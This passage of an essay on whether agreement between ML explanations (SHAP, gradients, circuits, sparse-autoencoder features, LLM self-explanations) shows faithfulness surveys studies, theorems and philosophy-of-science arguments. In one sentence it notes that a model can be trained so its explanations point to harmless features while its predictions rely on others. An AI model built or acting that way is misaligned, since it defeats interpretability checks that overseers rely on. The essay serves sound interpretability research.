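On sentences from film reviews, where guessing would be right about half the time, the "untrained" classifiers were right 21%, 22%, 30% and 80% of the time. With only two classes, swapping the labels of the model with 21% accuracy would make it right 79% of the time. This suggests that the models retained a fairly good ability to separate positive sentences from negative ones, although three of the four had the labels reversed.

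A small example shows why the new layers might barely affect how gradients rank words. Suppose the encoder reduces a text of two words to one number, h = 5x₁ + x₂, and the layers on top multiply h by w. The gradient is (5w, w), which is (10, 2) for a trained w of 2 and (−1.5, −0.3) for a random w of −0.3. The first word's gradient is larger in absolute value for every w except zero. Zafar and colleagues scored each token by the length of its gradient, which discards the sign. SHAP scores keep their signs, so a ranking by signed score reverses when w becomes negative. A real encoder outputs hundreds of numbers, which gives the top layers more influence than in this example.

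On this reading, the gradient explanations may be faithful to all three models, which share most of their machinery. Their agreement would then come from pretraining and not from learning the task. SHAP's results are better evidence of task learning, because most of its agreement disappears when the top layers are random. The exception is RoBERTa on full film reviews, where SHAP's score was 50 between the trained models and 85 between the trained and "untrained" ones. That "untrained" model almost never changed its prediction, whichever tokens Zafar and colleagues removed.

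The two columns of scores also cover different texts, because Zafar and colleagues compared explanations only where two models predicted the same class. For BERT on film-review sentences, the trained models agreed on 94% of predictions. The trained and "untrained" models could have agreed on at most 34%, given their accuracies. A better control would also randomise the encoder, which Zafar and colleagues suggest for future work.

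Zafar and colleagues also removed tokens from each text in order of importance until the prediction changed. For the "untrained" BERT model on film-review sentences, this meant removing 26% of the tokens in SHAP's order and 49% in random order. They count this as a failure, because a method beat random scores on a model that had not learned the task. But a model with random top layers still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words. The result is a reason not to take a good score on such a test as a sign that the model has learned something sensible.

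In a follow-up, *More Than Words* scored whole sentences instead of tokens. With SHAP, this lowered the overlap between trained and "untrained" models in 10 of 12 cases. For BERT on film reviews, the top-scoring quarters shared no sentence in 49% of cases. That is close to chance for short reviews, since two random picks of two sentences from eight share none 54% of the time. The follow-up also ran SHAP ten times on each input, and scoring sentences made the runs agree more for both trained and "untrained" models.

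### Smoothing

A method can also raise agreement by removing the detail on which explanations differ. For example, two models might each use a different single pixel in a row of five. Their faithful maps could be (0, 6, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 6, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Suppose a blur then replaces each score with the average of itself and its neighbours, counting anything beyond the ends as zero. The maps become (2, 2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2, 2), and their similarity rises to 0.33 only because both now highlight the middle pixel, which neither model uses.

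SmoothGrad averages over nearby inputs instead of neighbouring pixels, and the result can still be faithful. Yeh and colleagues, who proposed max-sensitivity, found that suitable smoothing can make explanations more stable and, by their measure, more faithful. So explanations that agree more after smoothing are not necessarily less faithful.

When Hedström and colleagues averaged explanations over 50 noisy copies, gradient-based maps of trained and randomised networks became much more alike. Noise in the maps had been hiding a pattern they shared, which cannot depend on the weights that the test had replaced. If two trained networks agree more after smoothing, this shared pattern may account for part of the increase. Comparing each with a randomised network, before and after smoothing, would show how much.

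### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Instead of changing the explanation, one can change the model. The explanation ensembles of Watson and colleagues do this for agreement between networks. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, do it for agreement between explanation methods on a single network. Their training minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

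where λ sets the balance. The disagreement term combines rank correlation with ordinary correlation, and it compares gradients with Integrated Gradients.

On a dataset of Californian house prices, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not use, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset, and the networks stayed more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

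This training rewards agreement without checking whether either explanation is right. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that consensus alone does not make a model more interpretable. They also suggest that an easy way to make Integrated Gradients match the plain gradient is to keep the gradient the same along the whole path to the input, which makes the model more linear. The explanations may then agree because the model is simpler, and they may be accurate, but they describe this simpler model rather than the one ordinary training would have produced.

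Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, offer some evidence that agreement and faithfulness can rise together. They trained text classifiers to resist small changes to the input and to match their attention to Integrated Gradients. They compared four classifiers trained from different seeds, using attention weights multiplied by their gradients as the explanation. The average Jaccard score for the top 25% of tokens rose from 0.36 to 0.49. The average score between these classifiers and one with random top layers stayed at 0.20, so the increase did not come from a pattern that appears regardless of what the top layers have learned.

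Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure faithfulness. Sufficiency is high if the tokens an explanation ranks highest are enough on their own for the model to make the same prediction, and comprehensiveness is high if removing those tokens lowers the model's confidence. For the classifiers of film-review sentences, both measures rose for every explanation method.

On reviews of musical instruments, however, the sufficiency of random scores rose from 0.16 to 0.52. Random scores cannot have become more faithful, so the new model must need less of the text to reach its prediction. On the same data, the sufficiency of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.17 to 0.58, only slightly more than that of random scores. Its comprehensiveness fell from 0.29 to 0.19, so even the direction of the change depends on the measure. The sufficiency of DeepLIFT rose from 0.21 to 0.82, a gain that the change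 in the random scores does not explain. Anyone who reports such gains should also report the change for random scores.

People can also train a model deliberately so that its explanations point to harmless features while its predictions depend on others.

### The same scores, opposite behaviour

Even without smoothing or special training, correct attributions for two models can agree while the models behave in opposite ways. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about methods that satisfy two common axioms, completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate parts, its attribution is the sum of the parts' attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

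A model with one feature shows the problem. Let f(x) = x. Let g(x) rise from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then fall in a straight line through 1 at x = 1 and keep falling. With a baseline of zero, completeness fixes the attribution:

| Model | Output at x = 1 | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| g | 1 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

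Both models give the same prediction, and all four explanations agree. But if x is an applicant's savings and the output is her chance of getting a loan, saving a little more raises that chance under f and lowers it under g. Adding other features doesn't remove the difficulty, because if a model adds a separate term for income, for example, the score for savings stays the same by linearity.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem in terms of a user who tries to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near an input, using only its attribution. Sensitivity is the user's worst-case chance of being right when the answer is yes, and specificity is the same chance when the answer is no. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks,

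sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing, and collecting matching attributions from more models would not help.

The theorem covers the worst case over a class of models, so attributions could still be useful for a typical trained network. If a user knew that the model was close to linear near the input, that would rule out g, and the score would be informative. The scores in the table correctly give the difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to read them as the effect of a small change. Plain gradients do not satisfy completeness, so the theorem does not apply to them, and here they would give the right sign for both models. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to decide exactly what they want to know and then test the model directly, for instance by raising the applicant's savings slightly and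 rerunning the model.

### Right about every model, wrong about the world

Explanations can also agree and be faithful to every model, but mislead anyone who wants to learn about the subject. This happens when all the models rely on the same misleading shortcut, as they could with the metal token in chest X-rays.

Suppose the training images come in equal numbers from two hospitals. The first puts a token in every X-ray, and 60% of its patients have pneumonia. The second uses no token, and 10% of its patients have pneumonia. A model that predicts pneumonia exactly when the token is present is right 75% of the time. If the signs of disease in the lungs are harder to learn, training with a hundred different seeds might produce only models that use the token.

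A faithful method would highlight the token every time. Agreement would be almost perfect, and the method would pass the randomised-model control, because the models learned to use the token and the highlight would disappear when the learned weights were randomised. An engineer could correctly conclude from the explanations what the models do, but a doctor would be wrong to take the agreement as a sign that the highlighted area has something to do with pneumonia.

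A metal token is easy to recognise as irrelevant, but a slight difference in exposure between the two hospitals' machines could affect the models in the same way and might appear as a medically plausible highlight over the lungs.

Testing the models on X-rays where the token does not predict pneumonia would reveal the problem. At a third hospital that puts a token in every X-ray but where only 10% of patients have pneumonia, all hundred models would be wrong 90% of the time, and every heat map would highlight the same area. Training more models on the original images would not help, because the token predicts the disease equally well for every seed.

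## How much should agreement raise confidence?

Agreement about the metal token is good evidence about the networks but poor evidence about pneumonia. The value of agreement therefore depends on the conclusion someone draws from it and on what else could have produced it. Scientists have the same problem when several theories or experiments give the same result, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about how much this should raise confidence in it.

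### Independent lies

The best-known early argument is in Levins (1966), *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Levins noted that even the most flexible mathematical models contain artificial assumptions, so a result may come from the simplifications and not from the biology. He proposed studying one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He called a result a robust theorem if the models led to similar results, and concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

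One of Levins's robust theorems holds that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. He derived it from three models: one with two distinct habitats, one with a continuous range of habitats, and one with a simple genetic system, which the other two leave out.

He also described a result that is not robust, that species with a higher natural growth rate have smaller populations on average. It follows from a standard equation,

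dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r its natural growth rate and K the number of animals the environment can support. Another biologist had derived the same result from different equations. But Levins traced both derivations to one doubtful property, which is that a high r also speeds up the crash when a population exceeds K. Subtracting a term px for losses to predators can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), so if K is 100 and p is 0.1, it settles at 50 when r is 0.2 and at 80 when r is 0.5.

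Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, uses probability to argue that agreement should raise confidence. If there are m ways of reaching a result, each with a probability p₀ of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is p₀ᵐ. With p₀ = 0.1 and three ways, that is one in a thousand. Wimsatt contrasts this with a single chain of reasoning, which fails if any step fails. A chain of ten steps, each with a 10% chance of error, is sound only 35% of the time.

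### When the lies share errors

The formula fails if the errors are not independent. Suppose half of each method's 10% chance of error comes from a source that all the methods share. Then the probability that they are all wrong is at least 5%, however many there are. With three methods, that is about fifty times the 0.1% probability for independent errors.

Orzack and Sober raised this problem against Levins in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). According to Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), they pointed out that Levins's method rules out independence because it requires the models to share a biological assumption. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins objected to their formal approach and repeated that an inference is more reliable when several models support it. That may be true, but it does not establish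 how much more reliable the inference is when the models share errors.

Wimsatt himself describes a case in which shared errors misled a field. Group selection is the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps a group survive or multiply. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. Yet in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm selection between individuals. Wade found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three, and five models made all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, which leaves out the more powerful effect. Some of the models came from biologists sympathetic to group selection, so a shared wish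 to dismiss the idea cannot explain the agreement.

A pool of retrained networks resembles those twelve models. The networks start from different weights but share an architecture, a dataset and a training recipe. A shared penalty on large weights alone can make them all treat two duplicate features alike.

### Ruling out rivals

Schupbach replies that independence is the wrong requirement, because some of the best cases of agreement in science lack it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first thought the motion was peculiar to the species he was studying, but the pollen of other plants moved too. He then tried inorganic materials, and these also moved, so a vital force in living matter could not be the cause.

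These experiments were far from independent. They shared most of their conditions, and any fault in the way Brown suspended the particles could have affected all of them. But each one ruled out a particular alternative explanation. Schupbach generalises from this that a new check counts if the favoured hypothesis would lead us to expect the same result again, while some surviving rival would lead us to expect a different one. The checks can be very similar, provided they differ in a way that would change the result if the rival were true.

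Schupbach's rule suggests which checks are worth making on an explanation that highlights, for example, one area of an X-ray.

| Check | Result that counts in its favour | Rival that this result helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Run the method again on the same model and image | Same area | The method's random sampling |
| Retrain with another seed | Same area | An accident of one network's starting weights |
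| Use a separately pretrained network | Same area | A quirk of one pretraining run |
| Randomise the learned weights | Different area | A pattern from the image or the method |
| Train on X-rays from other hospitals | Same area | A shortcut in the original data |

Retraining a model with a hundred seeds and comparing the explanations repeats the same check a hundred times. The first few repetitions are useful, but after that the main other possible reasons for the agreement are ones that this check cannot rule out.

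Schupbach also works out how much a successful check should raise confidence when the hypotheses are mutually exclusive. The increase depends on how plausible the eliminated rival was at the start and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. Eliminating a rival that was implausible from the start, or that earlier checks had already made improbable, adds almost nothing.

### This model or the task?

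Agreement might support the claim that an explanation is faithful to a particular model, or the claim that a feature matters for the task. Either claim can be true without the other. Ranking x₁ first is faithful to the copied-column model with a = 0.9 but wrong about the task. If a model uses the token, an explanation that highlights the lungs is unfaithful to it, even though the lungs do matter for diagnosing pneumonia.

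Explanations of other models are only indirect evidence for a claim about one model. They can show that the explanation method behaves sensibly, but not which features that one model used.

Agreement between models is more direct evidence about the task than agreement between explanations of similar inputs. Suppose an explanation method is faithful and finds the same top feature in ten networks trained with different seeds. If that feature came first in only 70% of such networks, it would come first in all ten less than 3% of the time. So it probably comes first in most networks trained in this way on these data. But the cause could still be the training recipe or a shortcut in the data, since changing the seed changes neither.

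Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that robustness is desirable to the extent that people want explanations to reveal real patterns in the world. On this view, a scientist looking for hypotheses about a disease should worry if another equally good model has a different explanation, because the explanation may depend only on which model the scientist happened to pick. Such disagreement need not worry someone who only wants to know how one model processed its data.

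Hancox-Li cites, as one example, Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin's analysis of data on criminal defendants. Among almost equally accurate models, criminal history was less important where race was more important. A faithful explanation of one of these models could show that the model gives race little importance, but not that race is unimportant in the data.

Hancox-Li extends the argument to uses of explanations that seem to concern only the model. Engineers use explanations to learn which features to process differently and what new data to collect, and a real pattern guides these improvements better than a quirk of the current version. People refused credit tend to take an explanation as a justification. Hancox-Li thinks that even an accurate explanation can misinform them if they receive only that one when a hundred equally good models might have produced others.

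An organisation with many equally accurate models may be tempted to choose the one whose explanation looks best, perhaps because race seems to play little part in it. This is a good reason to ask how the organisation chose its model. Agreement between explanations would remove this opportunity if it held across all the good models, not just a few that the organisation selected.

The argument's weak point is independence. Hancox-Li calls an explanation robust if people can generate it in several ways that are at least partly independent, but leaves open whether models in a Rashomon set meet that condition. Hancox-Li also notes that classifiers learn from observations, so agreement between them has an empirical basis that agreement between purely theoretical models may lack. But networks that differ only in their seeds all learned from the same observations. "Real patterns" also include some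 that a doctor might not want, such as the link between the token and pneumonia in the two hospitals' data.

### Testing each method before comparing methods

Agreement between different explanation methods raises the same problems. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems*, argue that it should count only after each method has passed a test of its own. They call agreement between methods explanatory robustness, and the quality that each method needs first explanation method robustness. For explanations of whole models, they define the latter by two conditions:

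D(f, g) < ε ⇒ d(E(f), E(g)) < δ

D(f, g) > ε′ ⇒ d(E(f), E(g)) > δ′

Here D measures the difference between two models, d measures the difference between their explanations, and people choose the four thresholds to suit the context. Similar models should get similar explanations, and clearly different models should get different ones. Parallel conditions apply to a single model's explanations of different inputs.

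Schuster and Boge consider neither kind of robustness sufficient, because several methods can agree and all be wrong, and a method that passes its own test can still contradict another that also passes. They also require the methods to have the same goal, since comparing an explanation of one prediction with an explanation of the whole model shows nothing.

Schuster and Boge's second condition, that different cases get different explanations, is the more valuable addition because it excludes methods that ignore the model. They count Adebayo and colleagues' results with randomised networks as violations of this condition, and Kindermans and colleagues' results with shifted digits as violations of the first. The second condition can be too strict, because different cases should sometimes have the same explanation, so Schuster and Boge offer a weaker version that only requires such matches to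 be improbable.

The first condition has a more serious problem. Schuster and Boge suggest that D can usually compare the models' output probabilities, which is a new form of the model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. For the copied-column models with a = 0.9 and a = 0.1, D would be zero on the data, and a faithful method would fail the condition. Schuster and Boge allow that some cases may need a measure that accounts for the models' architecture, but these two models differ only in their weights.

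Different methods can also share weaknesses. SHAP and LIME both test the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in the training data, so one strange response from the model could distort both explanations. This weakens Schuster and Boge's suggestion that agreement between SHAP, LIME and heat maps would make an artefact unlikely because the methods are prone to different errors. Comparing methods is most informative when they handle missing features differently.

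Schuster and Boge acknowledge that the studies they cite show only that an explanation's failure to meet their criteria is a reason to distrust it. They leave the question of how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct to future experiments.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how agreement and a control contribute. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a method is faithful, a 0.2 probability that its output is an artefact that ignores the model, and a 0.3 probability that it is mostly noise. The analyst compares explanations from pairs of equivalent models. The probability that two explanations agree is 0.9 if the method is faithful, 1 if its output is an artefact and 0.2 if it is noise. All these numbers are invented. If the comparisons are independent once we know which hypothesis is true, Bayes' rule gives the probability of faithfulness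 after n agreements:

P = (0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.2 × 1ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.2ⁿ)

If the analyst also runs a randomised-model control, the probability that the explanation changes is 0.9 for a faithful method, 0.05 for an artefact and 0.8 for noise.

| Evidence | Faithful | Artefact | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One agreement | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Three agreements | 0.64 | 0.35 | less than 0.01 |
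| Ten agreements | 0.47 | 0.53 | less than 0.01 |
| Explanation changes in the control, no comparisons | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Three agreements, and explanation changes in the control | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first agreement raises confidence because noise would probably not have produced it. After three agreements, noise is almost ruled out, and the remaining question is whether the method is faithful or its output is an artefact. Agreement can't show that the method is faithful, because an artefact would produce agreement even more reliably. Each further agreement multiplies the odds of faithfulness over artefact by 0.9/1, so they slowly fall. Passing the control multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.05, or 18.

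This fits Schupbach's account of what a check is worth. After three agreements, ruling out noise completely would raise the probability of faithfulness only from 0.643 to 0.646, while ruling out the artefact would raise it to 0.99. But used without any comparisons, the control leaves a 0.34 probability of noise, because an explanation that is only noise would change in the control too. If the explanation had stayed the same in the control after three agreements, the probability of faithfulness would have fallen to 0.16.

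The figures depend on several assumptions, some of which matter a great deal.

- **How often artefacts agree.** The fall after ten agreements occurs because 1 is greater than 0.9. If artefacts also agreed 90% of the time, the probability of faithfulness would level off at 0.71. If they agreed 80% of the time, it would reach 0.89 after ten agreements.
- **How often equivalent models reason alike.** A faithful method agrees 90% of the time only if the models usually have the same reasons. Where duplicate features make that a matter of chance, the figure might be 0.5, and one agreement would then lower the probability of faithfulness slightly, to 0.49. With the other numbers unchanged, agreement is favourable evidence only if a faithful method agrees more than 52% of the time.
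- **Independence.** Five models form ten pairs, but if four of them have explanations that closely match the fifth's, the other six pairs are bound to agree fairly well too. Ten agreements of this kind are worth about four, which would give 0.62 instead of 0.47.
- **The control.** In a picture with only one object, a faithful explanation might change just 30% of the time. An unchanged explanation after three agreements would then lower the probability of faithfulness to 0.57, not 0.16.
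- **The list of hypotheses.** A method might depend on the weights but still misreport the model's reasons, for example because it smooths its scores too much. Suppose this has a probability of 0.1, taken from the 0.5 for faithfulness, and that such a method always agrees and passes the control 90% of the time. Three agreements and a passed control then give 0.72 instead of 0.96.

The calculation also assumes that only one of the hypotheses can be true, but a heat map may reflect both the model's reasons and the outline of the object. Schupbach shows that checks can support a hypothesis even when its rivals could also be true, though the gain in confidence is then harder to calculate. Any probability the analyst reaches concerns the method's faithfulness to models, not whether a feature matters for the task.

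### What disagreement shows

With the same invented numbers, a faithful method disagrees 10% of the time, an artefact never does, and noise does 80% of the time. If the first comparison is a disagreement, the probability of faithfulness falls from 0.5 to 0.17. But if a disagreement follows three agreements, the probability rises from 0.64 to 0.95, because noise would rarely have produced the three agreements and an artefact could not have produced the disagreement. If artefacts disagreed 2% of the time, the probability would rise only to about 0.87. Explanations that usually agree but sometimes differ can therefore be better evidence of faithfulness than explanations that never differ.

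Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, also see value in failing to find robustness, and Wimsatt includes explaining such failures as a step in the analysis. If sampling noise does not explain why two retrained models get different explanations, the analyst can test the contrast between them, which matching explanations do not offer. Suppose the first model's explanation highlights the token and the second's highlights the lungs. If both are faithful, an X-ray with a token and healthy lungs should make the first model predict pneumonia and the second predict no pneumonia. If that happens, the disagreement becomes evidence for the explanation method. If both models respond only to the lungs, the method was wrong about the first.

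Disagreement between methods can expose an artefact. Schupbach describes mesosomes, bag-shaped structures seen in early electron microscope pictures of bacteria. They appeared only when samples were prepared in certain ways, and biologists concluded that the preparation had created them. The same inference works for explanations only if the methods measure the same thing, and gradients and Shapley values measure different things.

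When the claim is about the task, a real difference between two equally good models may mean only that their top features carry the same information. A researcher can check this by retraining the models without each feature in turn and then without both. If accuracy falls only when both are removed, the task depends on the information they share.

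## What does agreement show for circuits, learned features and written explanations?

Feature attributions identify which parts of an input mattered, but not what the model did with them. Three other kinds of explanation try to go further:

- A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe produces a certain behaviour, together with an account of the steps it performs.
- A learned feature is a pattern in a network's activations that stands for something recognisable, such as a mention of a city.
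- A written explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer.

Researchers have checked whether circuits, learned features and written explanations stay the same when the network is retrained, the explanation method is rerun on the same network, or the input is reworded.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add on a 59-hour clock. They repeated the training many times, varying the starting weights, the width of the network and how much it could use attention.

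Networks with perfect accuracy turned out to work in different ways. Many of them arranged the numbers around a circle, and Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms for adding on it. The Clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles and reads off the number at the resulting angle. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers and checks which slice of the disc it falls in. Each algorithm gives every candidate answer c a score:

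Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, but the Pizza score shrinks as a and b get further apart. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the two sums are 8 and 10. Networks get round this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

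This task has only 3,481 possible inputs, so two networks can give the same answer on every one. SHAP values computed from those answers cannot then distinguish the networks, but gradients can. The cosine similarity between the gradients for the two inputs averaged 0.99 in a typical Pizza network and 0.33 in a typical Clock network.

Which algorithm a network learned depended heavily on its design. Clock was more common with strong attention and Pizza with weak attention, so networks that differ only in their seeds may agree because they share a design. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones met Zhong and colleagues' criterion for arranging the numbers in a circle. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including this one. The criterion was strict, so some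 of the other networks may have had imperfect circles, but Zhong and colleagues also found numbers arranged along lines and more complicated curves.

### Are Clock and Pizza really different?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one more general algorithm. The algorithm resembles finding a number below 91 from two clues, that it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first clue allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both. On this account, each neuron provides a rougher clue by responding to a group of neighbouring numbers on its circle, and the network outputs the answer that best fits all the clues. Clock and Pizza would then be two ways of producing the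 clues.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that Clock does not occur naturally. They trained 703 networks of four designs from different random starts and recorded which inputs each neuron responded to most strongly. The designs associated with Clock and Pizza gave nearly the same results. They also examined one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the same disc-shaped arrangement in the first hidden layer of both.

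This is good evidence that the two kinds of network share a first step. They still differ in the gradients and output scores that Zhong and colleagues measured, though these may be differences of degree. Whether the networks agree also depends on how detailed the description is. At the coarsest level, any two networks that always add correctly agree, because both compute the sum. Anyone who claims that separately trained networks learn the same algorithm therefore has to specify what would count as a different one.

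### One task, three accounts

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a wider family of tasks. In one of them, the network receives two ways of rearranging five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. They trained networks on seven such tasks with four seeds each, and used 50 seeds for the five-object task.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all the networks used one method, which turns each of the two rearrangements into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and finds the answer that best fits the product. But several sets of matrices can represent the same rearrangements. The simplest set records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, as 1 or −1. Networks trained from different seeds learned different sets, and different numbers of them. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that the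 networks share a general principle but not the particular features and circuits.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the training with the same design, using 128 networks for five objects and 100 for six. Apart from the odd-or-even case, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. Instead, nearly all the neurons responded to sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as all those sending the first object to the fifth place. The networks seemed to find the answer by ruling out such sets. Most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted the coset account equally well.

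In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both accounts incomplete. They trained 100 more networks on the five-object task, and every one showed both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. They then tested the explanations by using them to prove a network's accuracy without trying every input. A complete enough explanation should allow a quick proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one.

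The coset account gave no accuracy guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues' account, which combines the two patterns, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half, and in many of these Wu and colleagues found specific ways in which the network departed from their account. A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rest on overly pessimistic assumptions. But the result shows that agreement on a pattern can establish little, since both patterns appeared in all 100 networks and the best available explanation covered only about half of them.

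### Searching the same network twice

The studies above compared different networks. Researchers can also keep one network fixed and repeat the search for an explanation, so any disagreement between the explanations must come from the search.

A common way to find learned features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each of a model's activations from a few patterns in a large dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose repeated this training and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, two runs shared about 30% of their features.

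That is far more overlap than chance would give, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost never close. But most of the features in one dictionary were missing from the other, even though both dictionaries came from the same language model.

A feature that one autoencoder learns and another misses can still be accurate. Suppose the activations are points spread evenly around a circle. One autoencoder could learn four features pointing up, down, left and right, and rebuild every point from at most two of them. Another could learn the four diagonals and do equally well. No feature in one dictionary would have a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any feature in the other, so a strict comparison would match none of them, even though both dictionaries describe the circle perfectly. As with the copied column, comparing individual items misses what the two descriptions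 share.

The search for circuits has a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate circuit. Several different circuits in the same network reproduced its behaviour on simple logical functions, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

Duplicate units are one way this can happen. Suppose a network has to output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Two hidden units each detect that case, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is on. A circuit with only the first unit reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, and so does a circuit with only the second. The two circuits share no hidden units, and each leaves out half of the network's mechanism. A search that always tried the first unit first would find the same circuit on every run, but only because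 of the search order.

### Explanations in a model's own words

A language model can explain its answer afterwards or reason in writing before it answers (chain of thought). Most tests of these explanations change the wording of the input or the written reasoning and check the effect on the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compared such tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows how many examples passed each test for three of the models when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

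| Test | What counts as a pass | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words into the input | Answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the new words | 65% | 47% | 58% |
| Suggest an answer | Answer stays the same, or the reasoning mentions the suggestion | 1% | 35% | 100% |
| Cut the reasoning short | Answer changes | 53% | 42% | 0% |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | Answer changes | 57% | 48% | 0% |
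| Add a mistake to the reasoning | Answer changes | 58% | 38% | 0% |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | Answer stays the same | 47% | 54% | 100% |

The tests give the same model very different scores. GPT-2's scores were extreme because its answers did not respond to the changes, so it passed whenever a test required the same answer and failed whenever a test required a different one. Its perfect scores are no more informative than those of an explanation method that always highlights the first word.

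There are other reasons for caution. These three models were right only 23% to 44% of the time on this task, where guessing would give 33%, so there may have been little reasoning to explain. The models all date from 2023 or earlier. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests three times on another task, the existing tests' results varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations each time.

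Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. A model could produce its answer by one internal process and a matching explanation by another. They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. However, a faithful explanation can fail some of the tests. If a model can answer a question without its written reasoning, its answer may stay the same despite a mistake in that reasoning, but this does not show that the original reasoning was unfaithful.

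Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, leaves the input unchanged. It uses SHAP to calculate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions. On the task in the table, with explanations written after the answer, LLaMA 2 7B scored −0.11 and its chat version scored 0.13. Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP is still a measure of self-consistency. A score can also be low because the model needs some input words only to write a grammatical explanation.

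In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) defend self-consistency checks as a measure of faithfulness, but apply them to more specific explanations. In one example, a model rejects a job applicant with a biology degree. When asked for a small edit to the CV that would change its answer, it replaces the degree with one in computer science. In a new conversation, the model is given only the edited CV and accepts the applicant, so the explanation passes the check.

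This check is stronger than a comparison of two explanations, because the edit amounts to a prediction about the model's behaviour, which the new conversation tests. Passing the check shows that the edit as a whole changes the answer, but not how the model uses the degree internally. An edit that rewrote the entire CV could also pass. Madsen and colleagues found that results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. For the largest LLaMA 2 model, edits of this kind worked for film reviews but not for the other three tasks, so the researchers advise against trusting such explanations in general.

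### Does training for consistency make explanations faithful?

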